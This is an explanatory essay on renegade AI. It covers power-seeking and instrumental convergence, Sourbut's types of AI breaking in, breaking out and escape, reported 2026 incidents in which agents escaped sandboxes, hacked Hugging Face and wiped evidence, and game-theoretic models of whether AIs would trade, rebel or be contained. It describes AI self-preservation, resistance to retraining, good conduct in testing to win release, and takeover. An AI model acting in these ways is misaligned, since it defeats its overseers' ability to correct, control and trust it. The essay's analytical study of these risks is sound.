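# Renegade AI systems, and whether other AIs would deter or contain them

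## The renegade problem and the claim that other AIs would solve it

A renegade AI, which many writers call a "rogue AI", is an artificial intelligence system that acts outside the control of anyone entitled to direct it, for ends they did not set. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because people alone might be unable to stop a superintelligent renegade. Some economists, computer scientists and futurists nevertheless expect a world with superintelligent AI to be mostly peaceful. They think an AI will usually gain more from cooperating than from rebelling, and that if one does rebel, the many other AIs will hold it in check.

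The view that other AIs would solve the renegade problem involves two kinds of protection. Deterrence discourages AIs from rebelling because they can expect to be worse off if other AIs catch or defeat them. Containment limits or ends a renegade's activity after it has begun. Both usually rely on many well-behaved AIs, meaning AIs that follow the law and their legitimate instructions, whatever their inner motives.

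### What it means to lose control of an AI

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) contrasts losing control of an AI with a nuclear meltdown. Contamination from a meltdown is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or defeat the clean-up crew. A capable AI that makes plans, and whose goals conflict with those of its operators, may work against every attempt to stop it. It might copy itself to other machines, get hold of money or mislead the people watching it, and it might be more intelligent than its operators.

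*How Rogue AIs may Arise*, an essay the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote when the early agent program Auto-GPT was new, defines a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. This definition depends on potential harm, while the definition of a renegade depends on control. A system that carried out its owner's order to commit mass murder would meet Bengio's definition while remaining under the owner's control, and a renegade might do very little damage.

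People can also lose control of an AI system by degrees. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three incidents from that summer at Level 2 of the Loss of Control Risk Schema. In these incidents, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke through their intended boundaries and acted against real systems without specific authorisation.

An AI is misaligned if its goals or conduct depart from what its developers or users intend, whether or not anyone has lost control of it. Carlsmith uses a narrower definition that separates misalignment from incompetence. He counts behaviour as misaligned only if it is unintended and arises from a problem with the system's objectives. If a system designed to make money on the stock market loses money because it wrongly predicts that a share will rise, the result is unintended, but the fault lies in the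 system's competence rather than its objective. Misaligned behaviour is typically competent, and Carlsmith likens it to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation.

He then distinguishes full from practical alignment. A fully aligned system would not engage in misaligned behaviour on any input that the laws of physics allow. A practically aligned system avoids such behaviour on the inputs it actually receives. The argument from other AIs mostly concerns systems that are practically but not fully aligned. Its proponents can accept that some systems would rebel given a good enough opportunity, and they count on the other AIs to prevent such opportunities from arising.

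The control problem is the problem of keeping AI systems under human direction, including systems more capable than their makers, so that people can still correct them, retrain them and switch them off. One approach, alignment research, tries to give systems the right goals. Another is AI control, which the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) use in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* to mean security for AI agents, meaning measures that restrict what an agent can do even if its goals are bad. Kapoor and Narayanan expect additional money to achieve more in control than in alignment, though they do not regard control as solved either.

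Success in both would still leave a problem that Bengio raised. Even if researchers knew how to build a safe superintelligence, somebody else might build an unsafe one, through carelessness, under competitive pressure or on purpose. If the method were widely available, one person or a small group could do it. A developer's safeguards cover only that developer's own systems, so dealing with an unsafe system built elsewhere would depend on what the rest of the world could do, including the great many AIs it will contain by then.

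### Why many different goals favour power

An AI could resist people without disliking them. The usual explanation is instrumental convergence, the idea that the same intermediate steps, above all gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, help with many different final goals. A system built to prove theorems and a system built to sell shoes have different final goals, but both could do more with extra computing power and would have to stay switched on to do anything.

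Carlsmith's hypothesis concerns systems that make plans and understand how power over people and the physical world would affect those plans. If such a system is not fully aligned, and some of its misaligned behaviour comes from planning towards a bad objective, we should expect that on at least some inputs it will, by default, seek power in ways its designers did not intend. This follows almost by definition, because power is whatever helps an agent achieve its objectives. Power can be thought of as the number of options an agent has, and having more options makes it more likely that they include an outcome the agent prefers.

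From the earlier work of Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro, Carlsmith takes a list of such intermediate goals:

- self-preservation, since a system that no longer exists cannot usually advance its objective;
- preventing changes to its goals, since a retrained system would pursue something else;
- improving its own cognitive abilities;
- developing better technology;
- acquiring resources.

In a small experiment, OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, so neither team had a direct incentive to touch the objects. The hiders learned to block the entrances to their room. The seekers then learned to get in using a ramp, and the hiders responded by first fetching the ramp and locking it inside the room with them. The ramp was of no obvious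 use to the hiders, who secured it because their opponents could use it. This suggests that competition adds a further motive for taking resources. The experiment is weak evidence about superintelligence, as Carlsmith acknowledges, because the environment was very simple, it is unclear how much planning took place, and the trainers were not trying to discourage the behaviour.

Misalignment does not always lead to power-seeking. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, cuts off one of two towns during certain storms. People could suffer badly, but the system is not trying to gain anything or to stop engineers from correcting it. A system that does have a reason to seek power also has a reason to behave well during testing, because being released would give it more influence than failing a test. Good conduct is therefore weaker evidence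 about an AI's goals than it first appears, which is why the definition of a well-behaved AI refers only to conduct.

### Breaking in, breaking out, escape and infiltration

By autumn 2026, newspapers were using the word "rogue" for several quite different events. In October, Oliver Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) sorted them into four types.

- Breaking in is gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's computer system, by technical means or by trickery. Human criminals do this every day, and Sourbut considers the damage, though it runs to trillions of dollars a year, largely manageable.
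- Breaking out is getting past the barriers that an AI's own operators have put around it, such as a sandbox, which is a restricted environment for testing.
- Full escape goes further. In the usual sense of the phrase, the system ends up running on machines that its developers do not control and perhaps cannot find.
- Insider infiltration concerns the opposite position, that of an AI which works against an organisation from within.

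Breaking in and breaking out had already happened when Sourbut wrote, while full escape and insider infiltration remained hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby". The best-known case involved both breaking out and breaking in. In July 2026, according to Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, OpenAI models found a way out of a sandbox and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned activity by agents it had been testing. Fortune (2026) described agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model that created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* also reported attempts to trick people into putting malware into an open-source software project, a kind of trickery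 that Sourbut includes under breaking in.

Commentators disagree about whether any of these systems should be called "rogue". One quoted in Fortune said that the agents in an Anthropic case had done exactly what people told them to do. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) read the exact prompt that testers had given to one set of agents and concluded that the models had broken no rules but had found loopholes and "behaved like a genie". A system that behaves this way can still count as misaligned, since it competently does something its designers did not intend. But the OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face to look for information that would help them complete their assigned test, whereas the debate about renegades mostly concerns systems with long-term goals of their own.

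Kapoor and Narayanan report that AI safety researchers have largely treated these events as a failure of alignment that will get worse as agents learn to reason covertly, while security practitioners have largely blamed companies for skipping basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan think known control methods would have prevented the July break-in. They also find it somewhat reassuring that the behaviour came to light while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. But as Carlsmith argued in 2021, more capable systems are better at predicting which attempts will be detected, so visible incidents could become rarer even if the systems' goals don't improve.

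### One dominant AI or many

How much other AIs could do about a renegade depends first on whether any of them are comparably powerful. A singleton is one agent or coalition that makes the final decisions for the whole world. A multipolar world contains several powerful AI systems, or several groups of people that have them, and none can overrule all the others.

A renegade might itself become the singleton. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, approach the subject from international relations, where scholars call the world of sovereign states an anarchy because no authority stands above them. A state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could replace that anarchy with a hierarchy. If the superintelligence escaped human control, it "might itself become the hierarch". Nobody would then be strong enough to deter or contain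 it.

Which of the two worlds arrives depends partly on what AI researchers call take-off, the transition from AI somewhat better than today's to far more capable AI. Carlsmith separates the speed of a take-off from its concentration. A fast take-off need not leave one actor far ahead, because several could advance quickly together. He also argues that multipolarity alone does not make a world safe. No single human institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have still lost out to humans. If nearly all the most capable systems sought power in unintended ways, and those systems drove most scientific and economic growth, people could end up powerless while the AIs kept competing with each other.

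But Carlsmith also provides the optimists' starting point, which is that the success of a bid for power depends on the strength of the opposition as well as the system's absolute capability. A future renegade would face people with much better means of detecting and constraining AI misbehaviour than existed in 2021, and some of those means would be AI systems. It might also have to contend with other misaligned systems that have different goals, though Carlsmith adds that these might cooperate with it instead. And a system that outperforms the best individual humans might not outperform the best human organisations once they have aligned AI of their own. Carlsmith did not think these considerations removed the danger. In 2021 he put his subjective probability of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and the following year he raised it to more than 10%.

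### The optimists

Several writers put much more weight than Carlsmith does on the opposition a renegade would face. They reach similar conclusions from rather different starting points.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, expects good AI to defeat bad AI. In a public Facebook exchange in 2019, he argued that people could respond to a dangerous machine by building a second one solely to neutralise it, and that the specialised machine would win if both had equal computing resources. LeCun also rejects much of the case for instrumental convergence. That same year, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the drive to dominate is a product of evolution and does not come with intelligence itself.

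The economist Robin Hanson, in his 2009 essay *Prefer Law to Values*, argued that people should care more about sharing a mutually acceptable law with future machines than about sharing values with them. David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, proposed in *Wired* in 2023 giving AIs distinct, verifiable identities so that rival AIs can hold one another to account, much as competing lawyers or companies do. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who has also worked at OpenAI, argued in his 2025 essay *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, and that the relative resources of aligned and unaligned AIs matter a great deal.

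Henry Thompson argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that even a misaligned, acquisitive superintelligence would hold back from taking everything. In *Of Homo Economicus and Superintelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans calls "AIs checking AIs" humanity's greatest hope. He suggests, as a possible first step, some form of registration on a distributed ledger, a record that many parties keep jointly.

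These writers disagree about whether AIs must be aligned. LeCun's and Barak's arguments require many AIs that are actually on the human side. Hanson's requires AIs that obey the law, for whatever reason. Brin relies on rivalry, which can restrain participants who are not especially virtuous, and Thompson's argument is meant to work even for an AI with thoroughly selfish goals. If alignment proved very hard, that would therefore badly weaken some of these positions and do much less damage to others.

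Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has argued the opposite, that natural selection will favour uncooperative AIs because they will probably spread more successfully than cooperative ones. The research group EleutherAI treated his claim as an open question when it built a model of competition between a cooperative and an uncooperative pool of AIs. The model's central estimate gives neither pool an advantage, with wide ranges in both directions. That estimate is an assumption fed into the model, so it reflects the modellers' uncertainty and is not evidence for either side.

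### The claim as a set of premises

None of these writers defends every part of the following argument. Put together, though, their positions amount to a claim with eight premises.

1. Rebellion does not pay. Even an AI with selfish or alien goals can expect to get more from trade and lawful activity than from theft or conquest, once it takes the risk of defeat into account.
2. Disputes end in deals. When powerful agents want incompatible things, they bargain, because fighting destroys resources that they could have divided. Rendall and colleagues mention several ways in which advanced AI could make this easier: it could help monitor agreements, reduce miscalculation and allow states to make binding commitments.
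3. Well-behaved AIs have more resources than renegades. They have the larger share of computing power, money, energy and physical equipment, and the gap is wide enough to decide a conflict.
4. Defence can keep up with attack. The offence-defence balance, or how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount spent on attack, does not favour the attacker so heavily that a small renegade can do intolerable damage before a larger force stops it.
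5. The well-behaved AIs do not fail or collude together. They avoid correlated failure, in which several AIs go wrong at once because they share a cause such as training data or design, and they do not cooperate with each other or with the renegade against the people they are meant to serve.
6. They can enforce rules. AIs can form a policing coalition, a group that jointly detects, restrains or disables renegades, and its sanctions work on other AIs.
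7. People and their AIs can stop a system that has escaped. They can find its copies, cut off its computing power and money, and keep it from coming back.
8. Humans keep control throughout. The AIs that do the policing remain answerable to people, during an emergency and after it.

The premises depend on one another. If rebelling were never in an AI's interest, there would be no escaped systems to hunt down, and Thompson's argument comes closest to that position. But whether rebelling is in an AI's interest depends partly on how likely a renegade is to be detected and defeated, so an AI's reasons for keeping the peace depend partly on the resources, defences and enforcement that back the law. Defeating renegades also wouldn't guarantee human control, because a coalition of AIs could defeat every renegade and still leave people with no say over the coalition.

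## Why a selfish AI might prefer trade to rebellion

Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, gives one of the most careful defences of the claim that rebellion is not in an AI's interest. He accepts most of what pessimists usually assume. His acquisitive AI gives human welfare no weight, and in most of his cases it is far stronger than any human government, yet he finds that it would often stop short of taking everything. The Marginal Revolution post *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025) complained that people who expect AI to end in disaster had failed to supply serious models, and shared Thompson's paper as one economist's contribution.

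### Trade, theft and punishment

Thompson begins with a case in which people can still punish the AI. The AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible and needs zinc, which people own. It moves first, and either buys the zinc at the market price or steals it. If it steals, people either do nothing or pay to impose a sanction, which recovers the zinc and punishes the AI. The punishment might be a fine, a cap on its electricity or computing power, loss of internet access, or forfeiture of a bond it had posted to guarantee good behaviour.

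Thompson leaves the payoffs as letters, but numbers in the same order make the reasoning easier to follow.

| Outcome | AI's payoff | People's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The AI trades | 4 | 6 |
| The AI steals and people do nothing | 10 | −8 |
| The AI steals and people punish it | −5 | −3 |

Economists solve a game like this by backward induction, which means starting from the last decision. After a theft, people lose 3 if they punish the AI and 8 if they don't, so they punish it. The AI can work this out before it moves, so it chooses to trade and get 4 rather than steal and get −5.

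If imposing the sanction lowered people's payoff by 12 instead of 3, they would rather put up with the theft. The AI knows this, so it would steal and get 10. The sanction would hurt the AI as much as before, but it would no longer deter theft because people wouldn't impose it. Thompson accepts that people would leave some thefts unpunished for this reason, much as societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much.

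His AI also knows that people can catch it. If it had only some chance of getting caught, trade would still be the better choice under the table's numbers as long as that chance was above 40%. But if a successful theft were worth 100 instead of 10, the chance would have to be above 91%. A penalty that deters an AI from stealing a warehouse of zinc might therefore do little to deter it from trying to seize a country. Other AIs could help people by making detection more likely and sanctions easier to impose.

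### When nobody can punish the AI

Thompson then makes the AI so strong that it can evade or undo any sanction. If it dealt with people only once, it would steal. In the first of his three extensions, though, other equally strong AIs are nearby, and people can move some of their production to a rival's territory. The game now repeats indefinitely. In each period the local AI can trade, steal everything or skim, which means taking part of the zinc and leaving people enough to make them stay.

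Suppose that stealing everything brings the AI 10 at once but only 2 in each later period, because people have left, while skimming brings 6 every period. The choice depends on the AI's discount factor, written δ, which is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. An AI with a δ of 0.9 is fairly patient, and one with a δ of 0.1 hardly cares about the future. Thompson finds that the AI will skim if

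δ(S − s) ≥ S − T,

where S is the first haul from stealing everything, s is the income in each period after that, and T is the income from skimming. With these numbers the condition is 8δ ≥ 4, so any AI with a δ of at least 0.5 will skim.

In this world, the AI takes some of what people make in every period and gives them nothing in return. It never trades with them, because it always gains more by skimming. The rival AIs needn't care about people either. They restrain the local AI only by giving people somewhere else to go, much as competing landlords restrain each other.

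This protection depends on the rivals taking less than the local AI would and not agreeing to divide people among themselves. In *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, James D. Miller points to the Scramble for Africa, when several technologically superior powers competed for the same continent. European states negotiated colonial borders with each other and extracted labour and resources from the people inside them. Thompson recognises that AIs might collude, and treats collusion as one way people could lose their option to exit.

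His second extension covers that situation, in which one AI, or a group acting together, rules everyone and people have no choices left to make. The AI's interest in what they produce still protects them. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting hold over a population acquires an "encompassing interest" in its output. If the AI takes everything today, people will have less reason to produce tomorrow, and the AI will have less to take. The same condition applies as before, with taxation in place of skimming, so a sufficiently patient AI taxes people and leaves them enough to keep working.

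Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. He warns that giving AIs short-term preferences to make them safer could backfire, because a powerful AI that ignores the future has no reason to leave people anything. But an AI can have a short horizon without anyone designing it that way. A system that expects its developer to replace it within months might see little value in next year's taxes, even if it could in principle last much longer.

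Thompson accepts that a patient monopolist AI might still enslave people, but argues that a rational slave-owner would provide food, healthcare and education wherever these raised output, and would avoid torture that lowered it. This incentive would limit gratuitous cruelty, but it would not protect people who are too old or ill to work.

In the last extension, the AI has no lasting stake in people, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same people and each expects only one chance to take anything. People now move first, choosing whether to produce a large surplus or only enough to live on. A surplus would tempt the AI to steal it, so they produce only enough to live on. The AI can then steal what little there is, ignore people, or pay them in advance for zinc that they will make later.

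Suppose that trading with people for zinc is worth 6 to the AI, ignoring them and using its time elsewhere is worth 3, and robbing them when they have almost nothing is worth 1. Because the zinc arrives later, the AI discounts the 6. It will pay in advance if it values a later payoff at least half as much as an immediate one. A less patient AI leaves people alone, and they barely get by. If the AI does pay, people have a reason to deliver, because otherwise it will recover the debt by taking what they have.

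Thompson regards this as the bleakest of his cases, although people get the full benefits of trade if the AI is patient enough to pay. The game in his model ends once people deliver the zinc, so the AI has no chance to take its payment back. The AI also can't force people to work. An AI that could do either would have much less need to offer credit, and people would be wise to ask for payment in something it couldn't easily take back, such as medical treatment.

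Thompson concludes from these cases that the worst outcome can occur only if people cannot impose credible sanctions, they have no exit, and the AI is short-sighted.

### Would people have anything left to offer?

In all three extensions, the AI holds back because it would lose something if people stopped working. In the first two, its income after a full theft falls to 2 a period because zinc takes human effort to produce. Suppose it could instead run the mines with its own robots and earn 7 a period once people were gone, while taxing them still brought in only 6. Stealing everything would then give it more at the start and in every later period, so it would steal however patient it was. A patient AI would have a stronger motive than an impatient one, because it would put more weight on the extra income later.

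So Thompson's result needs a further condition: the AI must be able to collect more from people than it could earn from their property without them. *AGI & War*, a reply to the economist Garett Jones, gives reasons to think this condition would fail. Powerful actors today usually trade with much weaker ones instead of destroying them, and Jones had suggested that this offers some reassurance about superintelligence. The reply accepts that trade makes sense at present. Most of the value of production goes to human workers, who are hard to control, so a conqueror would destroy much of what it hoped to gain.

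Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people in every area, would change this calculation. According to the reply, the value of human work would fall to the cost of running an AI to do the same job. People would then live off their property, which is much easier to steal than labour. In the reply's example, the United States annexes Mexico, kills its population and fills the country with copies of American AIs. If the copies did the work Mexicans had done, the United States would gain Mexico's natural resources and keep most of the benefits of trade.

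The usual answer is that people can keep a comparative advantage even if AIs are better at everything. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. Alice could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour but charges $300, so Alice saves money by hiring her. A superintelligence might likewise hire people to maintain its servers because its own capacity is worth more elsewhere. Thompson makes the same point in a footnote, and his AI's whole interest in human output depends on it.

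Alice hires Betty because Alice's time is limited. An AI can copy itself, so its limit is more likely to be chips or energy, and Salib and Goldstein show that its incentive to trade depends heavily on which. People don't need advanced chips to survive, so if chips are scarce, an AI could gain by giving people goods it can easily produce in exchange for work that would otherwise use up its computing power. If energy is scarce, the AI would use less of it by doing the work itself, because people need energy to live. It would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and leave people to starve. Salib and Goldstein hope that a very capable AI would end the energy shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors, but it is only a hope that energy would stop being scarce before chips do.

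Even if chips remain the limit, comparative advantage guarantees only that some exchange could benefit both sides, not that people would earn a living wage. If a robot could maintain servers for the equivalent of a dollar a day, the AI would have no reason to pay a person more than that for the same work. Even if people gained from trade, they could still be occupying land that the AI would rather use for something else.

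That problem would remain even if the AI wanted very little from Earth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines AIs surrounding the Sun with energy collectors. Leaving a gap for Earth would reduce the energy they collect by about one part in two billion. He compares this with asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune, which Arnault could easily afford but which we have no reason to expect him to send.

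The best reply is that leaving people their sunlight would take so little from an AI that even a very small reason to do so would be enough. If blocking the sunlight carried even a one-in-a-billion chance that the AI would lose everything, the expected loss would be greater than the value of the sunlight. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could create such risks deliberately, for example with an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an AI takeover. This would hurt an AI far more than it hurt people, who could do without most of the lost production. But sparing people is also risky, because they might build another superintelligence, and a cautious AI could consider that threat much more important than a little sunlight.

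Thompson also considers an AI that doesn't need anything people make but harms them through a side effect, such as pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that they would be willing to pay more if the harm were greater. This works only if people own something the AI wants and cannot take.

The case for trade is harder to defend if AIs can cheaply replace human labour. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade in resources alone would protect people only until the AIs had acquired the resources. A better answer relies on the AIs' own interest in property law. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests that AIs might gain more from the protection of property rights than from violating them. If many AIs hold property and cannot defend all of it against each other, each has a reason to uphold the rules, and taking property from people would weaken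 a rule that protects its own. This could keep people safe after their labour had lost its value, but only if the AIs apply the same rule to human property, and they might instead agree to protect only each other's.

Orangutans are a common illustration of this danger. Voluntary exchange has made people much richer but has done little for orangutans, even though orangutans can do some things better than people. They take no part in the human economy, and people have taken much of their land. Optimists sometimes mention bees, which people have good reason to protect because they pollinate crops. Both examples suggest that a weaker species is safest when it does something useful that would be hard to replace.

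Unlike orangutans, people can understand an offer, keep a promise, organise a threat and go to court, and they will design the first powerful AIs and the laws under which those AIs operate. These advantages are greatest early on, though, and they don't stop people from making systematic mistakes about what is good for them. A superintelligence could offer people deals that they would accept freely and later regret, and they could lose their property this way without any theft.

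Thompson's argument explains much better why an AI would keep the peace while it still needs people than why it would do so afterwards. Even while the AI needs people, the argument describes only what a rational, well-informed AI would do. An AI that overestimated its chances of winning could still rebel, and with many AIs in the world, a single such mistake would produce a renegade.

### An AI that cannot control its own helpers

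Gans offers another reason for restraint that doesn't depend on people being useful. He uses a model called a jungle economy, in which the strong take what the weak have. In this economy, an AI that is stronger than everyone else and always has a use for more resources will end up with everything. But a newly built paperclip AI doesn't start with that much power, and Gans asks how it would acquire it.

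His answer depends on the assumption that an AI can improve itself only by building other AIs with narrower goals, since specialists can go further than a single generalist. To gain power, the paperclip AI would have to switch on another AI whose goal was to accumulate power. That AI would have different aims from its maker, would want more resources than its maker had, and would soon be stronger. It would take the paperclip AI's resources along with everyone else's, so the paperclip AI could not make any paperclips.

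The paperclip AI would face the same control problem that people face when they build a superintelligence. If it foresees this, it will leave the power-seeking AI switched off and trade for its metal. It could still build AIs to research better ways of making paperclips, because those AIs wouldn't have the power to take anything from it.

Gans considers whether a superintelligence might be better than people at writing goals, and so could build a helper that would gather power, hand it over and stop. He doubts this would work, because the helper could never be certain that its job was finished. It would therefore have a reason to stay switched on and keep accumulating power in case more were needed. He concedes that his result fails if an AI can improve itself directly while keeping its original goals, and he leaves open whether one could.

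An AI might also avoid the problem by copying itself, because copies with the same goals wouldn't have the conflict that drives Gans's result. Salib and Goldstein point out that copies able to coordinate would in effect be a single decision-maker. Thompson doesn't rely on Gans's argument, because he assumes an AI strong enough to control any AI it delegates to. Gans's argument is most plausible for an intermediate period, when AIs can build dangerous successors but don't yet know how to align them.

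The argument covers only AIs that begin with some goal other than power. In *AI and the paperclip problem*, a shorter version published by VoxEU, Gans says the greater risk may be an old-fashioned one, in which a person gives an AI the goal of acquiring power and it succeeds.

### Giving AIs something to lose

Thompson's first game assumes that an AI can buy zinc, but under present law an AI cannot own the money, enforce the contract or keep what it has bought. Salib and Goldstein, a legal scholar and a philosopher, argue that this gives a misaligned AI little reason to behave. Its developer owns it, and would rather have an AI that shares 80% of the developer's goals than one that shares 40%. An AI that already expects its owner to delete or retrain it has little to fear from further punishment, so legal duties alone wouldn't help much.

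They describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. If people and AIs ignore each other, each side gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side therefore gets 2,000 more by attacking a peaceful opponent and 1,000 more by attacking an aggressive one, so both attack. For people, attacking can mean just switching the AI off or retraining it, since either would stop it from pursuing its goal.

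Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be switched off wouldn't solve this. Because it would benefit AIs at people's expense, people would be tempted to withdraw it, especially if they expected AIs to become more powerful. A peace contract would also fail, because after a successful attack there might be no court in which to sue.

One proposal is to give AIs ordinary legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations already can. An AI could then supply a new vaccine in return for computing power to use as it wished. Both sides would gain, and a court can enforce a bargain of that size. In a model of such trade, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and the exchanges continue until somebody attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a successful attack.

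That total leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more exchanges, but this is true only if both sides are patient enough. If each exchange is worth even 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of them adds up to only 3,000, and attacking yields more. The total exceeds 5,000 only if the value falls by less than 0.06% from one exchange to the next. With daily exchanges, that allows a discount of about 20% a year, but with yearly exchanges, almost any impatience would make attacking the better choice. The numbers are only illustrative, as Salib and Goldstein say, but the point about patience holds whenever trade brings small gains over a long time and an attack brings a large one at once.

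Evidence from human societies supports the general idea that trade can restrain violence. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less conflict between them. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Most studies also find that countries which depend on each other economically fight less. But all these groups needed each other's labour, and none of them could replace the other with copies of itself.

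Even when peaceful trade is worth more than attack, mutual attack is also a stable outcome. An AI that expects people to attack gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by continuing to trade. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, so that AIs have reason to believe people intend to cooperate. They also argue that granting rights too soon would do little harm, because the public would unite to override the rights if AIs did something frightening. These two claims are in tension, because an AI can rely less on rights that people can easily take away.

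The rights could also backfire if an AI traded peacefully until it had enough money to buy weapons, influence or the means of making itself more capable, and then attacked once it no longer needed people. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs comprehensive privacy or any right to copy themselves or improve their own abilities freely. To keep their property, AIs might have to disclose how they used computing power and stay out of weapons and politics. Penalties would reflect how much a violation had helped the AI towards uncontrollable power, even if it had not yet hurt anyone.

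Salib and Goldstein don't expect any of this to restrain an AI that could defeat humanity at almost no risk and had no use for human work. Their proposal is for moderately powerful AIs, which could do great harm but still have something to lose. It would require people to give up some control over these AIs. A misaligned AI that could earn and spend its own money would have less reason to escape, partly because it would already have some of the freedom it might otherwise escape to get.

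## When bargaining between powerful agents breaks down

An AI with property and contracts to lose may still want something that people or other AIs also want. Thompson mostly discusses the case of an AI too strong for anyone to fight, but many disputes would involve parties that could seriously harm each other. Optimists expect such parties to make a deal instead of fighting.

This idea comes from the study of war between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders ever fight if both sides know in advance that war is costly. War can be tempting because no world government exists to stop it, or because a leader expects to gain more from it than it costs, but neither fact explains why the two sides fail to find a settlement that both would prefer.

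### A deal that both sides prefer

Suppose A and B want the same resources, worth 100. If they go to war, A wins everything with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 in the fighting. War is therefore worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70, and B the rest, is better for both than war.

Fearon's bargaining range is the set of divisions that both sides prefer to war. If p is side A's chance of victory, and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are the costs of war to A and B as shares of the prize, the range for A's share runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>. The range is wider when war is more costly.

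A bargaining range exists even if the two sides have nothing in common and one is far stronger, but the stronger side gets much better terms. If A were a superintelligence with a 0.99 probability of winning all 100 units at stake, and fighting used up 1 unit, A could expect to get 98 by fighting. B could then avoid a war by bargaining but get no more than 2.

Fearon assumes that neither side likes to gamble. He thinks this is true of most leaders, with Hitler a possible exception, but it might not be true of an AI. Suppose A's goal makes any share below 80 of the 100 useless to it, and B won't accept less than 30. No split satisfies both, so A will fight.

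Fearon also assumes that the sides can divide the prize. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over who should take the Spanish throne, which two princes could not easily share. Fearon finds an indivisible prize the least convincing explanation for war, because rivals can usually pay each other, trade one issue for another, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. He takes two other explanations more seriously. Each side may have private information that it has reason to hide or misstate, or the sides may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

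### Secrets and bluffs

Two sides that disagree about who would win a war may together expect more from fighting than any deal can give them. Suppose they are dividing something worth 100, the winner of a war would take all of it, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. If A puts its chance of victory at 60% and B puts its own at 65%, A wants at least 50 and B wants at least 55, which is more than the 100 available. With these losses, no deal is possible once the two estimates add up to more than 120%.

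If both sides are fully rational, they can disagree like this only because they have different information. They could avoid a war by sharing it, but each may do better by keeping it secret. Before their war in 1904, Russia's leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own reformed army. But the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it. An AI that had discovered an unknown flaw in its opponents' computers would face the same difficulty, because they could repair the flaw as soon as the AI revealed it.

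War can also happen when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose A doesn't know whether a war would cost B 10 or 30. If A demands 70, B will accept in either case. If A demands 90, B will accept only if its cost is 30. Otherwise they fight, and war is worth 50 to A. If A thinks there is a 70% chance that B's cost is 30, demanding 90 is worth 78 on average, more than the certain 70, so A demands 90 and accepts a 30% risk of war.

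B can't prevent this by announcing that its cost is only 10, because it would say the same thing if its cost were 30. In July 1914 German leaders discounted Russia's warnings for much the same reason, and their foreign secretary expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, B has to do something it would avoid if it were less willing to fight, such as mobilising its army, and this can make war more likely.

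### Promises from a growing power

The second explanation applies even if neither side has secrets. Suppose A and B agree that A will get 60 and B 40, but the division takes effect only next year, when A's chance of winning a war will have risen to 0.9. A could then get 80 by fighting, so it can insist on at least 80, leaving B at most 20. B does better by fighting now, which gets it 30. Both would prefer the original deal to fighting now, but nobody could make A keep its promise. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it once its position improves.

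As Fearon points out, a declining power, B, may start a war with a rising rival, A, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once A is stronger. B may do this even if it doesn't believe A will attack later. Better information wouldn't prevent this, because B already understands A's situation perfectly.

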